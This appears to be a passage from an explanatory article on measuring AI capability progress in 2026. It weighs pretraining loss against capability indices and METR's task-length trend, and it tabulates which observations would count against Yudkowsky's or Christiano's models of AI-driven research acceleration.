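Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and time to find better ways of training models.

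Loss doesn't capture every gain in capability. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured this effect across reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best of these models overall. Measuring loss alone would therefore leave out about half of their progress, though the proportion may differ at the leading companies.

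A fast fall in loss can also overstate progress. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend in 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's index did not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much at long tasks.

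Direct tests of ability also show rapid progress. KIberblick reports METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What would count against each model

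| Measurement | Against Yudkowsky | Against Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the research | AI does nearly all of it for a year or more and nothing runs away | AI goes from doing little to doing nearly all within weeks |
| Overall speed-up | It takes years to rise from twofold to tenfold | It stays close to 1 until a single new model raises it tenfold |
| Generation time | It stays at several months after AI takes over the research | It drops from months to hours between two releases |
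| Doublings in efficiency | They still take months when AI does the research | They shrink from months to days with almost nothing in between |

Todd concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has so far made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. This overall speed-up favours Christiano's view, because he expects such a middle stage.

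The share of work at Anthropic that AI does largely independently grew from 1% to 26% in five months, and fewer than two more doublings would bring it to 100%. If AI takes over the rest as quickly, people and AI will work together for a much shorter time than he expects. But the remaining work may take longer to hand over because it includes choosing goals, where Claude is weakest.

gw puts five to six months between one model generation, that of March 2026, and the next, GPT-6.2. Even one generation would take longer than the month that Yudkowsky suggested.

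Pretraining loss is a poor test of Yudkowsky's model, because a smooth fall in loss could still produce sudden changes in ability. In response to OpenAI's graph, he said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Repeated tests of research skill are more useful. They would support Christiano if several generations of AI matched the best experts at designing experiments before one could run the whole research loop, and Yudkowsky if one small drop in loss turned a research assistant into an independent researcher.
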